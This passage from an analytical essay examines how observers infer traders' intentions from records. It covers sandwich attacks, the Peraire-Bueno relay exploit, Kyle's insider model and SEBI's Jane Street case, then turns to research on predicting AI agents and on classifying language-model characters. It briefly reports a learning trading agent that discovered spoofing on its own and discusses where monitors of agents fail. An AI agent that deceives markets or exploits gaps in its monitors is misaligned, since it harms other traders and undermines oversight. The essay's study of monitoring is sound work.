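Private routes remove that last advantage. Mancino and Rezzoli found that about 40% of people who suffered a public sandwich switched to a private route within 60 days. But they also confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on private orders in November and December 2024, which cost the victims about $409,000. A completed transaction looks the same on the blockchain whether the order was public or private. To tell the difference, a researcher needs an archive of the orders waiting in the public pool at the time, and an archive can miss an order that was visible only briefly.

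If the order really was private, a sandwich around it is stronger evidence of a leak than one around a public order. Only the businesses that handled the order should have known about it, so one of them probably exploited it or passed it on, but the blockchain doesn't record which one. Fees are also less useful as evidence than they were, because traders can now send a bundle of transactions to a block builder in a fixed order and no longer need to outbid the victim.

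### The Peraire-Bueno prosecution

In April 2023, two brothers who had studied at MIT, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from sandwich programs in 12 seconds. The resulting transactions are on a public blockchain, and prosecutors and the brothers agreed about most of what happened. But prosecutors called it fraud, while the brothers argued that crypto traders generally accept such tactics, as Steptoe's *From MIT to Federal Trial* explains.

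The brothers ran a validator, a computer that takes turns with others to add the next block of transactions. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the scheme. The brothers posted eight transactions as bait, and the programs prepared sandwiches around them. Validators normally receive a finished block from a specialist builder through a relay, which withholds the contents until the validator has signed a summary. The brothers signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay released the contents without checking those fields, and the brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own.

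The programs' purchases went through, but their sales did not, so they were left with nearly worthless tokens. In one example from the trial, a program paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. The purchase was the first step of a sandwich trade, but someone who saw only that purchase would think it was an absurd mistake.

The brothers could set this trap because they had correctly predicted what kind of order would attract programs that profit from sandwiches. They did not need access to the programs' code.

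Prosecutors offered the brothers' alleged web searches as evidence of their state of mind. According to DL News, these included "how to wash crypto", "top crypto lawyers" and "wire fraud statute of limitations". Somebody who had made $25 million in a way nobody had tried before might look for a lawyer even if he believed it was legal, but a search for ways to launder the money is harder to explain innocently.

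A jury could not reach a verdict in 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges, and there will be no retrial. She found that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence someone's decision. The false fields did not affect what the relay did. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that crypto lawyers welcomed the defeat of the prosecution's "honest validator" theory, which one critic feared would let the government write its own code of conduct for validators.

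The ruling therefore did not settle what the brothers intended. Clarke said the question was not whether their conduct was right or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. She called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". On a futures exchange, orders that the trader never meant to complete would immediately have raised the question of spoofing. The same public record can therefore be harmless or incriminating depending on the market's rules, even when nobody disputes what the traders knew.

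### An informed trader who hides

The cases so far involve knowledge of somebody's order. A trader may instead know something about the share itself, such as next week's earnings. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), the economist Albert Kyle modelled how such a trader would behave if she wanted to hide what she knew.

The share's true value v has a mean of p₀ and a standard deviation of s. One trader knows v and orders x shares. Other people order a total of u shares for reasons unrelated to v, and u has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of n. A market maker sees only the total, x + u, and sets the price at which everyone trades. Competition forces the market maker to set that price at the best estimate of v.

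In equilibrium, the trader's order is proportional to her information and the price is proportional to the total order:

x = b(v − p₀) and p = p₀ + k(x + u).

Three steps give the values of b and k.

1. The trader expects to earn x(v − p₀ − kx), because her own order raises the price by kx. This is largest when x = (v − p₀) ÷ 2k, so b = 1 ÷ 2k.
2. The market maker's best estimate of v gives k = bs² ÷ (b²s² + n²), which is the part of the order flow that reflects information, converted into dollars per share.
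3. Putting the first result into the second gives b²s² = n². Therefore b = n ÷ s and k = s ÷ 2n.

If the standard deviation is $2 for the value and 1,000 shares for the other orders, b is 500 and k is 0.001. The trader buys 500 shares for every dollar the share is underpriced, and every 1,000 shares of net buying raise the price by $1.

If the share is worth $3 more than expected, she buys 1,500. Suppose other people sell 400 on balance. The market maker sees net buying of 1,100 and raises the price by $1.10, so she earns $1.90 a share, or $2,850. Buying more would push the price up too far.

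The price reveals half the variance of her information. Her order has a variance of b²s², which equals n², the variance of everyone else's. Half of the variation in total orders therefore comes from her and half from other people, so the price can explain only half of the variation in v. The variance left over falls from 4 to 2, and the standard deviation from $2 to about $1.41. (In Kyle's version with continuous trading, she releases her information gradually, and by the end the price reflects all of it.)

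### Reading information from an order

An outside observer with account labels can learn much more from the record than the market maker can. If he knows that this account belongs to the informed trader, that she wants profit, and that she expects the usual amount of other trading, he can divide her single order of 1,500 shares by 500 and recover exactly what she knew, which is that the share is worth $3 more than expected. This reverses the usual procedure in inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer assumes what the agent believes and infers what it wants.

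His answer is only as reliable as those assumptions. If she expected other people to trade twice as much, she would buy 1,000 shares per dollar, and 1,500 shares would mean only $1.50.

The observer would also be wrong if the account belonged to a hedger. A company that has promised its staff 1,500 shares next year might buy them today to protect itself against a rise in the price. The observer would again infer $3 of good news, although the company had no such news.

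If a single hedger places all the other orders in Kyle's model, an observer can't tell from an order's size whether it came from the hedger or the informed trader. Both traders' orders are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 shares (500 × $2 for the informed trader). An order of any size is therefore equally likely from either of them, and an observer who began with even odds would still have even odds after seeing it.

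### What would settle it

An observer could tell these two traders apart by comparing many of their orders with the share's true value, if that value became known after each order. In Kyle's model, the informed trader always buys when the share is underpriced and sells when it is overpriced. The hedger does so only half the time, and would trade in the right direction ten times in a row about once in 1,024 tries. The observer needs a long run of orders, but many insiders trade only once, before a single announcement.

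For a single order, the best evidence is often in another record. The company's promise to its staff would appear in its accounts, and a fund's hedge might appear in its futures trades. The hedging explanation becomes much more likely if the order's size and timing fit such an exposure. If the exposure doesn't exist, the observer can rule out that explanation, though other explanations may remain.

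A leak is hard to tell from good research, because a skilled analyst and an insider could both be right ten times out of ten. An investigator can check whether the trader does as well on companies where she has no contacts, or whether her success ends when a contact changes jobs. Both comparisons use the transaction record, but the investigator also needs other evidence of who her contacts were.

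Even if the trader had the information, she might have bought for another reason. Indian law makes that defence difficult. In August 2026 the country's Supreme Court held that trading while holding unpublished, price-sensitive information is enough to presume insider trading, whether or not the trader made money (Mittal, 2026, *Insider Trading Presumed When Person Having Confidential Information Trades*). A regulator relying on this presumption doesn't have to show why she traded, but still has to show that she had the information.

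## Can one record decide between two objectives? The Jane Street case

A regulator and a trader can agree on which trades took place but disagree about their purpose. On 3 July 2025 SEBI barred the American trading firm Jane Street from India's markets until it deposited 48.4 billion rupees in alleged unlawful gains. SEBI accuses the firm of trading bank shares to move a share index so that its much larger bets on that index would pay more. Jane Street denies this and describes its trades as conventional index arbitrage (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). An index arbitrageur profits when the same index has different prices in two markets. Both accounts say the firm wanted profit, but they differ on whether it traded the shares to move the index or to profit from a price difference.

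Most of the public evidence is in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), a circular that reproduces SEBI's 105-page interim order. SEBI issued the order without a hearing and calls its findings prima facie. SEBI's lawyers said in October 2026 that the investigation was ongoing.

### Index options on expiry day

The Bank Nifty index tracks the shares of 12 Indian banks. A call option on the index pays its owner if the index ends above a fixed level, called the strike, and a put option pays if the index ends below it. The payment depends on the banks' average share prices over the last half hour of trading on the day the option expires.

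A trader who sells a call and buys a put with the same strike has in effect sold the index. Suppose the strike is 47,000, the call brings in 480 points and the put costs 145. She has in effect sold the index at 47,000 + 480 − 145 = 47,335. If the index ends at 46,064, the put pays 936 and she keeps the net 335 she collected, for a gain of 1,271.

Now suppose she can also buy the banks' shares at prices that put the index at 46,814. She has bought at 46,814 and sold at 47,335, so she makes 521 points wherever the index ends. If it ends at 46,064, she loses 750 on the shares and gains 1,271 on the options. If it ends at 48,000, she gains 1,186 on the shares and loses 665 on the options. This is index arbitrage, and SEBI's order describes this kind of trade as a normal link between the two markets.

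A manipulator would instead buy enough shares to raise the index, sell a much larger amount of the index through options while it was high, and then sell the shares. This is conceivable in India because the options market is much bigger than the share market. SEBI converted options trades into equivalent amounts of shares and found that on 17 January 2024, an expiry day, trading in Bank Nifty options was worth 353 times trading in the banks' shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks.

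### 17 January 2024

HDFC Bank had published disappointing results the evening before, and the index opened at 46,574, down from 48,125. Between 9:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought a net 43.7 billion rupees (4,370 crore) of bank shares and futures on them. It accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in most of the banks.

Over the same period, Jane Street sold calls and bought puts, which added 321 billion rupees to its bearish exposure. These options would gain as much from a small fall in the index as a short position of 321 billion rupees in its shares. The added exposure was 7.3 times the amount Jane Street had spent on shares and futures.

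From 11:49 until the close, Jane Street sold 53.7 billion rupees of shares and futures. The index ended the day at 46,064. The firm lost 616 million rupees on the shares and futures and made 7.35 billion on Bank Nifty options.

SEBI argues that nobody would make these share trades for their own sake, because such large, hurried trades tend to lose money. It concludes that, on the balance of probabilities, the firm bought in the morning to make calls more expensive and puts cheaper, and sold in the afternoon to push the index down before the options expired. Jane Street had told SEBI in August 2024 that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta" (delta is the sensitivity of its positions to the index). SEBI dismissed this as a bland statement.

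### Did the purchases raise the index?

In its order, SEBI compared each of Jane Street's trades with the trade just before it to show that the firm pushed prices up. If a share last traded at 990.00 rupees and Jane Street bought at 990.25, SEBI added 0.25 to the firm's total. It subtracted the difference when the firm bought below the last price. For ICICI Bank, the morning's total was +1,652.85 rupees, although the share cost about 990 rupees and fell by 6.45 over the period. SEBI attributed the remaining −1,659.30 rupees to the rest of the market.

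By the same method, Jane Street's trades would have raised the index as a whole by 49,048 points, and everyone else's would have lowered it by 49,194. This is implausible because the index stood at about 47,000, so Jane Street's trades alone would have more than doubled it.

The totals are so large because prices constantly jump between the bid and the ask. Suppose the bid is 990.00 and the ask is 990.20. A buyer pays the ask, a seller then accepts the bid, and they repeat this 1,000 times. On SEBI's measure, the buyer has pushed the price up by 200 rupees and the seller has pushed it down by 200, but the price hasn't moved. Finance scholars call this "bid-ask bounce", and Richard Roll published a method in 1984 for estimating the spread from it.

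SEBI's measure shows that Jane Street often paid the ask instead of waiting for a seller, so it was in a hurry. But an arbitrageur also has to trade quickly, before somebody else closes the price gap. The figure for the rest of the market adds nothing, since SEBI calculated it by subtraction.

SEBI also says that the purchases raised prices "or supported" them, so it can attribute any rise to Jane Street and say that any fall would have been larger without the purchases. That may be true, but it means no price movement could count against the allegation.

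A better estimate would compare the index with what it would have been without the purchases. Kyle's model has a parameter for the price change per share of net buying, and a researcher could estimate a similar one from ordinary days. Even a small effect could have made manipulation profitable. On the options Jane Street added that morning, each index point was worth about 6.8 million rupees (321 billion ÷ 47,000). If the purchases raised Jane Street's average selling price for the index by 90 points, or 0.2%, the extra profit would have covered the 616 million rupee loss. A firm doing around a fifth of the trading could plausibly have had that much effect, but SEBI didn't estimate the effect.

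### Was there a gap to close?

If Jane Street was doing arbitrage, the options must have implied a higher price for the index than the shares did. SEBI published option prices for the first eight minutes of trading, so anyone can check this. The table below uses the options with a strike of 47,000 and the calculation from the earlier example. The last column adds up SEBI's price-impact figures for Jane Street in the six largest banks, as a rough guide to when the firm was buying most urgently.

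| Minute | Index at end of minute | Index level implied by options | Gap | Jane Street's price-impact total (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 | 41 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 | 211 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 | 198 |
| 9:18 | 47,060 | 47,178 | 118 | 22 |
| 9:19 | 47,107 | 47,209 | 102 | 2 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 | −2 |
| 9:21 | 47,169 | 47,197 | 28 | 94 |
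| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 | 300 |

There was a large gap. At the end of the first minute, a trader who sold the index through options and bought the shares could have locked in about 1.1% before costs. The true gap may have been somewhat smaller, because an index can lag behind the market in the first seconds of a volatile day. Jane Street traded in the right direction to profit from the gap, which closed within eight minutes.

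These prices also fit poorly with SEBI's claim that the rising index misled options traders. After the first minute, the index rose by 363 points while the level implied by options fell by about 150. Options traders had already priced in a higher index before it rose. SEBI could reply that without Jane Street's purchases, the level implied by options would have fallen to meet the index instead. The index did fall by more than 1,100 points later in the day.

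The timing of the purchases is less favourable to Jane Street. An arbitrageur should buy most urgently when the gap is widest. Jane Street was active at 9:16 and 9:17, but it did almost nothing at 9:19 and 9:20, when the gap was about 100 points. It was most aggressive at 9:22, although the gap had already fallen to 28 points by the start of that minute.

The same column is another reason to doubt SEBI's measure. The index rose by 8 points in the minute when Jane Street's total was highest, but by 83 points in the two minutes when its total was close to zero.

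About five sixths of Jane Street's morning purchases in these six banks came after 9:22, as did nearly three quarters of its new option exposure. SEBI's order has no table of option prices for that period. Arbitrage might explain the later trades if the gap kept reopening, but it can't if the gap stayed near 10 points.

### What each explanation predicts

| | An arbitrageur would | A manipulator would | What happened on 17 January | Which explanation it supports |
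|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price gap | Trade only when there is one | Not need one | Large gap at first, almost none by 9:22, unknown afterwards | Arbitrage, for the first few minutes |
| Size of the two sides | Keep them roughly equal | Make the option side much larger | Option side 7.3 times as large | Not pure arbitrage |
| Urgency | Hurry while the gap lasts | Trade fast enough to move prices | Jane Street often paid the ask | Either |
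| Unwinding | Close both sides together, or sell the shares in the last half hour | Sell the shares while the options are still open | Share sales began at 11:49, with the options still open | Manipulation |
| Result on the shares | Lose money if the market falls | Usually lose money | Loss of 616 million rupees | Either |
| Source of profit | The gap | The options, helped by its own effect on the index | Mostly the options' gain as the index fell | Not pure arbitrage |

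The biggest problem for Jane Street's account is the difference in size between its option and share positions. Only the part of the option position that matched the shares could have been arbitrage. Even if the firm had captured a gap of 521 points on all 43.7 billion rupees of its purchases, it would have made about 490 million rupees. It made about 6.7 billion that day after its loss on the shares, so more than 90% of the profit came from sources other than arbitrage, mainly being bearish on a day when the index fell.

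But an unequal position doesn't prove manipulation. A firm that thought the options were overpriced might have wanted to sell more of them than it could match with shares. Matching all 321 billion rupees would have taken more than the share market's entire turnover that day, which was 292 billion. Such a firm would have been making a bet and hedging a small part of it. That explanation fits the morning's trades at least as well as arbitrage or manipulation, the two that SEBI and Jane Street have argued about.

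Hedging, or "removing unwanted delta", explains Jane Street's afternoon trades less well than its morning trades. Its bearish exposure in the expiring options grew from 394 billion rupees at 11:47 to 466 billion at 13:53. Some of that growth may have been automatic, because puts become more sensitive to the index as it falls. Either way, a firm that held shares to offset this exposure had a reason to keep them or buy more. Jane Street was selling them, which made it more bearish overall.

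Jane Street also sold about 10 billion rupees more than it had bought. Nearly all of the difference was in HDFC Bank futures. It bought 67 million rupees' worth of them in the morning and sold 9.56 billion rupees' worth in the afternoon. An arbitrageur who was just closing a position would have sold only what it held.

Jane Street might have had bullish positions elsewhere that made these sales sensible. Those positions were probably not in Bank Nifty options with later expiry dates, because its holdings in those options made about 720 million rupees on a day when the index fell. They could have been in other indices or other countries, which SEBI's tables for that day don't cover.

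SEBI relies heavily on the loss on shares, but both explanations predict it. The arbitrageur in the earlier example lost 750 points on her shares and still made a riskless profit. The loss suggests that the share trades and the option trades were part of one strategy, which Jane Street doesn't dispute.

### How SEBI chose the days

SEBI ranked the days from January 2023 to March 2025 by Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30, and kept the 19 that were expiry days. After examining these minute by minute, it kept 17 and added one from an earlier review. It found the pattern of 17 January, the most profitable day, on 15 of the 18. On those 15 days, Jane Street made 39.1 billion rupees on the options and lost 2 billion on shares and futures.

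This is a reasonable way to decide where to look, and SEBI states that profits are no evidence of illegality. But the choice of days affects how much the repetition proves, as it did with the episodes at Flotron's trial. If a firm made large, partly hedged bets on every expiry day, its best days would all show a small loss on shares and a large gain on options. The missing comparison is with days when Jane Street traded the same way and the index moved against it. There is plenty of other trading to examine, because the 18 days account for only about a tenth of the firm's profit on index options in the period.

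### Selling in the last hour

SEBI found a different pattern in the trading on the other three days, which it calls "extended marking the close". On 10 July 2024 Jane Street traded little in the banks' shares until 14:30. In the last hour it sold 28 billion rupees of bank shares, bank futures and index futures, and accounted for more than 35% of trading in each of the bank futures it sold. Its bearish exposure in the options expiring that day grew from 272 billion rupees to 442 billion in the same hour.

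This looks less like arbitrage than the January trades do. An arbitrageur who sells futures takes an offsetting bullish position in options, but here both positions were bearish. A firm that was bullish elsewhere might still have an innocent reason to sell futures in the last half hour, because it would need to replace the protection it loses when its bearish options expire. An observer would need to see the firm's other positions to know whether it had anything to protect.

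SEBI also wrote that the index fell sharply in the last 45 to 60 minutes, but in its own tables Bank Nifty futures traded at 52,283 when Jane Street started selling and 52,312 when it finished, and stayed within a range of 120 points, or about 0.2%. Futures on eight of the 11 banks also ended the hour higher. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that Jane Street's lawyer, Darius Khambata, made a similar argument, telling the tribunal that index stocks rose when the firm sold. The argument weakens SEBI's account of that hour but doesn't refute the allegation, because prices might have risen further without the sales.

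In February 2025 the National Stock Exchange, on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street to avoid large option positions and this kind of trading. SEBI says the firm traded this way again on three days in May, this time in the broader Nifty index. On 15 May it bought 74 billion rupees of futures in the last two hours while holding options that would gain from a rise. SEBI regards the continued trading as defiance, but it is weak evidence of purpose, since a firm that believed its strategy was lawful might also have carried on.

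### The earlier reports and the missing logs

Jane Street told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears challenges to SEBI's decisions, that two official reports had already found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). The National Stock Exchange produced one in November 2024, and SEBI's own surveillance department produced the other in December 2024. Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes 12 of the 21 days in SEBI's case, among them 17 January.

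If Jane Street describes the reports correctly, specialists with access to the exchange's data looked at many of the same trades and didn't reach SEBI's conclusion. That would be good evidence that the record is ambiguous. It wouldn't show that the firm was innocent, because finding no evidence of manipulation is different from finding evidence that there was none. SEBI's order mentions that the exchange submitted its report, but not what the exchange concluded. SEBI set up a new team in December 2024, and by February that team had reached the opposite view. Jane Street wants to see the complaint that it says led SEBI to set up the new team.

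The firm has also asked for order logs with times, prices, quantities and the names of its counterparties. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports SEBI's reply that it has handed over everything it relied on, and that it removed the names because it doesn't accuse anyone of colluding with Jane Street. SEBI says it has supplied more than 10 gigabytes of data. SEBI called the requests "absurd" and accused the firm of delay, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). SEBI's lawyer argued that the firm should explain its strategy instead, and said that SEBI would probably withdraw the order if satisfied with the explanation.

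Even without a charge of collusion, the names are relevant to SEBI's claim that small investors were misled. If most of the buyers of Jane Street's calls that morning were professional firms that also traded the shares, they could see the gap for themselves. But SEBI may not legally need to prove that claim, since its order cites a Supreme Court ruling that proof of manipulation is enough, without further proof that investors were induced to trade.

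The tribunal reserved its order on 21 October 2026, which means it will announce its decision later. No ruling appears in news reports up to early December. The appeal concerns access to documents, so even a ruling for Jane Street wouldn't decide whether it manipulated the index. SEBI lifted the trading ban in July 2025 after the firm deposited the money, but as of October 2026 Jane Street had not resumed trading in India.

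### What would settle it

The exchange's data could show more about Jane Street's objective than SEBI's order does. An analyst could calculate the gap between option and share prices for every second of every expiry day, then check when Jane Street bought shares. Arbitrage would be the better explanation if the firm bought whenever a gap opened, even on days when it held few options, and manipulation would be the better explanation if it bought when there was no gap, but only while building a large option position. The test should also include days when the firm lost money and its positions in other indices and countries.

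That test would be less useful if Jane Street had two purposes. A firm could start buying shares to exploit a real gap, notice that its purchases also helped its options, and buy more than it needed. Its trades would then follow both the gap and the option position.

The firm's program and internal messages would help more here. Any large trader has to estimate how much its own orders will move the price. An arbitrageur's program is designed to keep that movement small because it is a cost, whereas a manipulator's counts it as a benefit to the option position. Jane Street has probably written some of this down, because it accused others in a lawsuit of using its secret Indian options strategy without permission, and a firm that sues over a strategy usually has to describe it. SEBI began its inquiry after press reports of that lawsuit.

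## Does an objective inferred in one setting predict behaviour in another?

SEBI has to work out what Jane Street was doing on past trading days, but someone who monitors a trading agent usually has to make decisions about its future, such as whether to raise its position limits or let it trade in a second market. A description of the agent's past behaviour helps with those decisions only if the agent will behave similarly under the new conditions.

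Byrd's learning agent discovered spoofing on its own in a market where its false bids fooled fast traders. Without those traders, false bids would have earned it little, and it might never have learned to place them. A monitor would then have found no spoofing in its record, but the agent could still have started to spoof after moving to a market with fast traders.

To predict this, a monitor would need to know both that the agent wants profit and what it expects to happen when it places a false bid. Even if the agent's objective is obvious, its behaviour can be hard to predict when the monitor is unsure what the agent expects.

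### Predicting an agent with a known objective

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer with an unlimited record of an agent's behaviour in one environment. The record shows the situations the agent faced, the actions it took and the payoff from each. The agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff according to its internal model of how its surroundings work. Then something in the environment changes, the agent learns of the change, and the observer has to predict what the agent will do.

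They assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the environment where it was observed. This is reasonable for an agent that learned there by trial and error. But a grounded agent could still expect almost anything under conditions it has never met, because internal models that make the same predictions in familiar conditions can make different ones in new conditions.

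An agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one action because, under every internal model that fits the record, some other action is better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action but one. Weak predictability may be enough for a monitor who only needs to know that the agent won't take a particular dangerous action.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover. Patients fall into five equally common types.

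| Patient type | Blood pressure | Result of A | Result of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Poor | Good |
| 2 | Raised | Poor | Good |
| 3 | Raised | Good | Poor |
| 4 | Normal | Good | Good |
| 5 | Raised | Poor | Poor |

The observer can't see the types, only how often each combination of blood pressure and result occurs with each treatment. B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI prefers B.

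Now a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everybody normal blood pressure. Types 1 and 4 already had normal blood pressure, so nothing changes for them. B works for both, and A works only for type 4. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond with normal blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. It might think B would work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%.

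B's advantage over A could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these figures were above zero. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the record equally well. In one, B would work for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%, so the AI would keep choosing B. In the other, B would work for 40% and A for 80%, so the AI would switch to A. The record still narrows the possibilities a little, because without it both figures would be −1.

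### The general rule

The theorem covers any change that fixes some feature of the environment at a value z, such as normal blood pressure. The agent may also see some context c before it acts. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. For each action d, let

- q(d) be how often z held when the agent took that action,
- p(d) be how often z and c both held, and
- y(d) be the average payoff when both held.

The agent is weakly predictable in context c if and only if there are two actions, d and d′, for which

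y(d)p(d) ÷ [p(d) + 1 − q(d)] − [y(d′)p(d′) + 1 − q(d′)] ÷ [p(d′) + 1 − q(d′)] > 0.

The first fraction is the lowest payoff the agent could expect from d after the change, and the second is the highest it could expect from d′. If the first is larger, the agent won't choose d′. If no pair of actions passes this test, the observer can't rule out any action.

The medical AI receives no context, so p equals q and both denominators are 1. For B against A, the formula gives 1 × 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = −0.4, as before.

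The same arithmetic applies to a trader. Suppose an exchange is about to fix the spread at two cents. A market maker can post an offer or sell at once, and her payoff is 1 if the trade makes money and 0 otherwise. In the past, when the spread was two cents, posting an offer made money 80% of the time and selling at once made money 40% of the time.

If the spread was two cents for 90% of the record, she must expect posting to succeed at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time and selling at once to succeed at most 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 46% of the time, so the observer can rule out selling at once. If the spread was two cents for only 60% of the record, the minimum for posting is 48% and the maximum for selling at once is 64%, so the observer can't rule out either action. The minimum and maximum are equal when the spread was two cents for about 71% of the record.

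Even if one action had always worked at a spread of two cents and the other never had, the spread would need to have been two cents for more than half of the record. Market crashes make up far less than half of the record, so the theorem is least useful for predicting behaviour in a crisis.

The requirement is so strict because the observer doesn't know why the spread was two cents on some days. Those may have been quiet days, and posting an offer may have worked for that reason. Fixing the spread on a busy day might have a different effect, and the market maker might know that. If the exchange had set the spread at random in the past, and the market maker knew it, the observer could use the old success rates without adjustment. A few weeks of random variation could therefore be more useful than years of ordinary records. Bellot and colleagues derive an intermediate case, in which a measured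 variable explains the link between the changed feature and the payoff. This narrows the range of possible behaviour but leaves some uncertainty.

### Weaker assumptions and vaguer changes

Bellot and colleagues extend the theorem to several environments. An agent grounded in more than one environment is easier to predict, much as observing an agent pursue one objective under several conditions helps to identify its reward function. Other extensions make the agent harder to predict, as the medical example shows.

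| Assumption about the medical AI | Lowest possible advantage of B over A | Lowest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| It is grounded, and the second drug gives everyone normal blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but its beliefs may differ slightly from the true probabilities | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but it pursues a stand-in for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
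| It is grounded, and 90% of its new patients have normal blood pressure for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| It is grounded, but knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the AI has learned its own measure of success, which counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes. If the observer knew nothing about how this measure related to recovery, both figures would fall to −1. The theorem therefore depends on the observer knowing the agent's objective at least approximately.

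The last row covers all vague changes. If a trader hears that an exchange has altered its matching rules, but not how, her past trades can't rule out any action in the new market. The figures for the change in the fourth row are not the best possible, so the AI might be more predictable than they suggest.

Bellot and colleagues also consider what the agent thinks would have happened if it had acted differently. In the original environment, the AI might believe that choosing B over A harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients, meaning that they would have recovered with A. An observer can't infer at all whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient from another group would have fared equally well. Every record is consistent with the agent believing that its decisions are perfectly fair.

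### How this differs from uncertainty about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the opposite, that the observer knows what the agent expects from each action and has to infer the reward. This leads to the problem Skalse and Abate identified, that reward functions which fit the old behaviour can disagree even about the best policy under new transitions.

Bellot and colleagues assume the observer knows the payoffs but not the agent's internal model. They try to identify the actions that model might lead to, not the model itself. An outside observer is usually unsure of both a real trader's objective and her beliefs, so neither theory covers all of the uncertainty.

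However, a forecaster doesn't need certainty. The bounds allow for every internal model that fits the record, however odd, which Bellot and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation. If most agents like the medical AI keep their old preferences after such a change, a forecast that it will keep choosing B could be right nine times out of ten, even though the theorem can't rule out A.

The theory also fits markets less well than hospitals. It assumes that effects do not feed back into their causes, and Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where such feedback matters. In a market, a large order moves the price, other traders react, and their reactions affect the next order.

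### Thirty-six characters in a maze

Experiments can measure how much of an agent's objectives observers recover in practice. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, play 36 different characters in a text adventure in the style of Dungeons & Dragons. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral stances from the Dungeons & Dragons grid, which crosses good, neutral and evil with lawful, neutral and chaotic.

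Each character crossed a grid of 100 rooms. Most rooms contained a moral dilemma, such as whether to help an officer with a corrupt scheme in return for power, and some contained objects to take or leave. A golden idol, for example, was valuable but heavy, so it suited a character who wanted wealth but not one who wanted speed.

Filtering left 10,338 games containing about 1.2 million action sequences. The researchers trained one neural network to recognise the motivation and another to recognise the moral stance, then tested both on 1,559 games not used to train either one.

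The first network recovered the motivation with 98 to 100% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The best network for moral stances was 34% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing. The first network recovered 1.95 of the 2 bits of information in a motivation label, while the stance network recovered only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits in a stance label.

Starace and Soule argue that helping a stranger reveals little about a character's stance, because the character might do so from duty, compassion, respect for the rules or a wish to keep things in balance. Betrayal has fewer explanations. The network correctly labelled 59% of chaotic evil characters but only 23% of lawful neutral ones. It seemed to use "true neutral", the middle of the grid, as a default for ambiguous characters, and 77% of the characters it gave that label had a different stance.

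When Starace and Soule raised the share of rooms with a moral dilemma from 30% to 81%, a simpler type of network inferred the characters' stances only slightly more accurately, rising from 19.2% to 23.0%. They leave open whether a much larger network could recover more from the same behaviour.

The instructions may partly explain the gap. The wealth character's prompt included "If it has value, you must have it", which nearly specifies which objects to take. The prompt for a moral stance named the stance and referred the model to a rulebook.

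The model also didn't always act out its stance convincingly. In one example, a warden offers a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, but the character reports the abuse to higher authorities. The scoring system gave this choice 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. Starace and Soule suspect safety training made the model less likely to act cruelly. A network that doesn't identify such a character as evil may be describing its behaviour correctly.

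### How far the results carry over

The experiment was in several ways easier than monitoring a real agent. The networks chose from a fixed list of labels, and every character had exactly one motivation and one stance from that list. Starace and Soule kept only games in which the character earned at least 70% of the points available for staying in character, which should have made both labels easier to recover.

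The networks also read text, including a question the character asked each turn, such as "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?" A transaction record contains nothing so revealing. A network that wasn't given the questions still recovered more than 99% of motivations, but it could read descriptions of the rooms and actions.

Starace and Soule then gave the same characters to three other language models and applied the networks without retraining them.

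| Model playing the characters | Moral stance correct | Motivation correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used for training) | 34.0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.4% | 64% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 25% |

The networks still recognised almost every wealth-seeking character but only 6 to 21% of the safety-seeking ones. They labelled 99% of the characters played by Llama 3.3 70B as lawful good. That model seemed to stay in character as well as the others, but its questions were much longer, averaging about 40 words instead of 14. The networks had apparently learned how Llama 3.1 8B expressed a motivation, and some of that didn't apply to other models.

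New networks trained on each model's games might do better, but Starace and Soule didn't test this. A monitor might not realise that retraining was necessary, because the old networks would still label every character.

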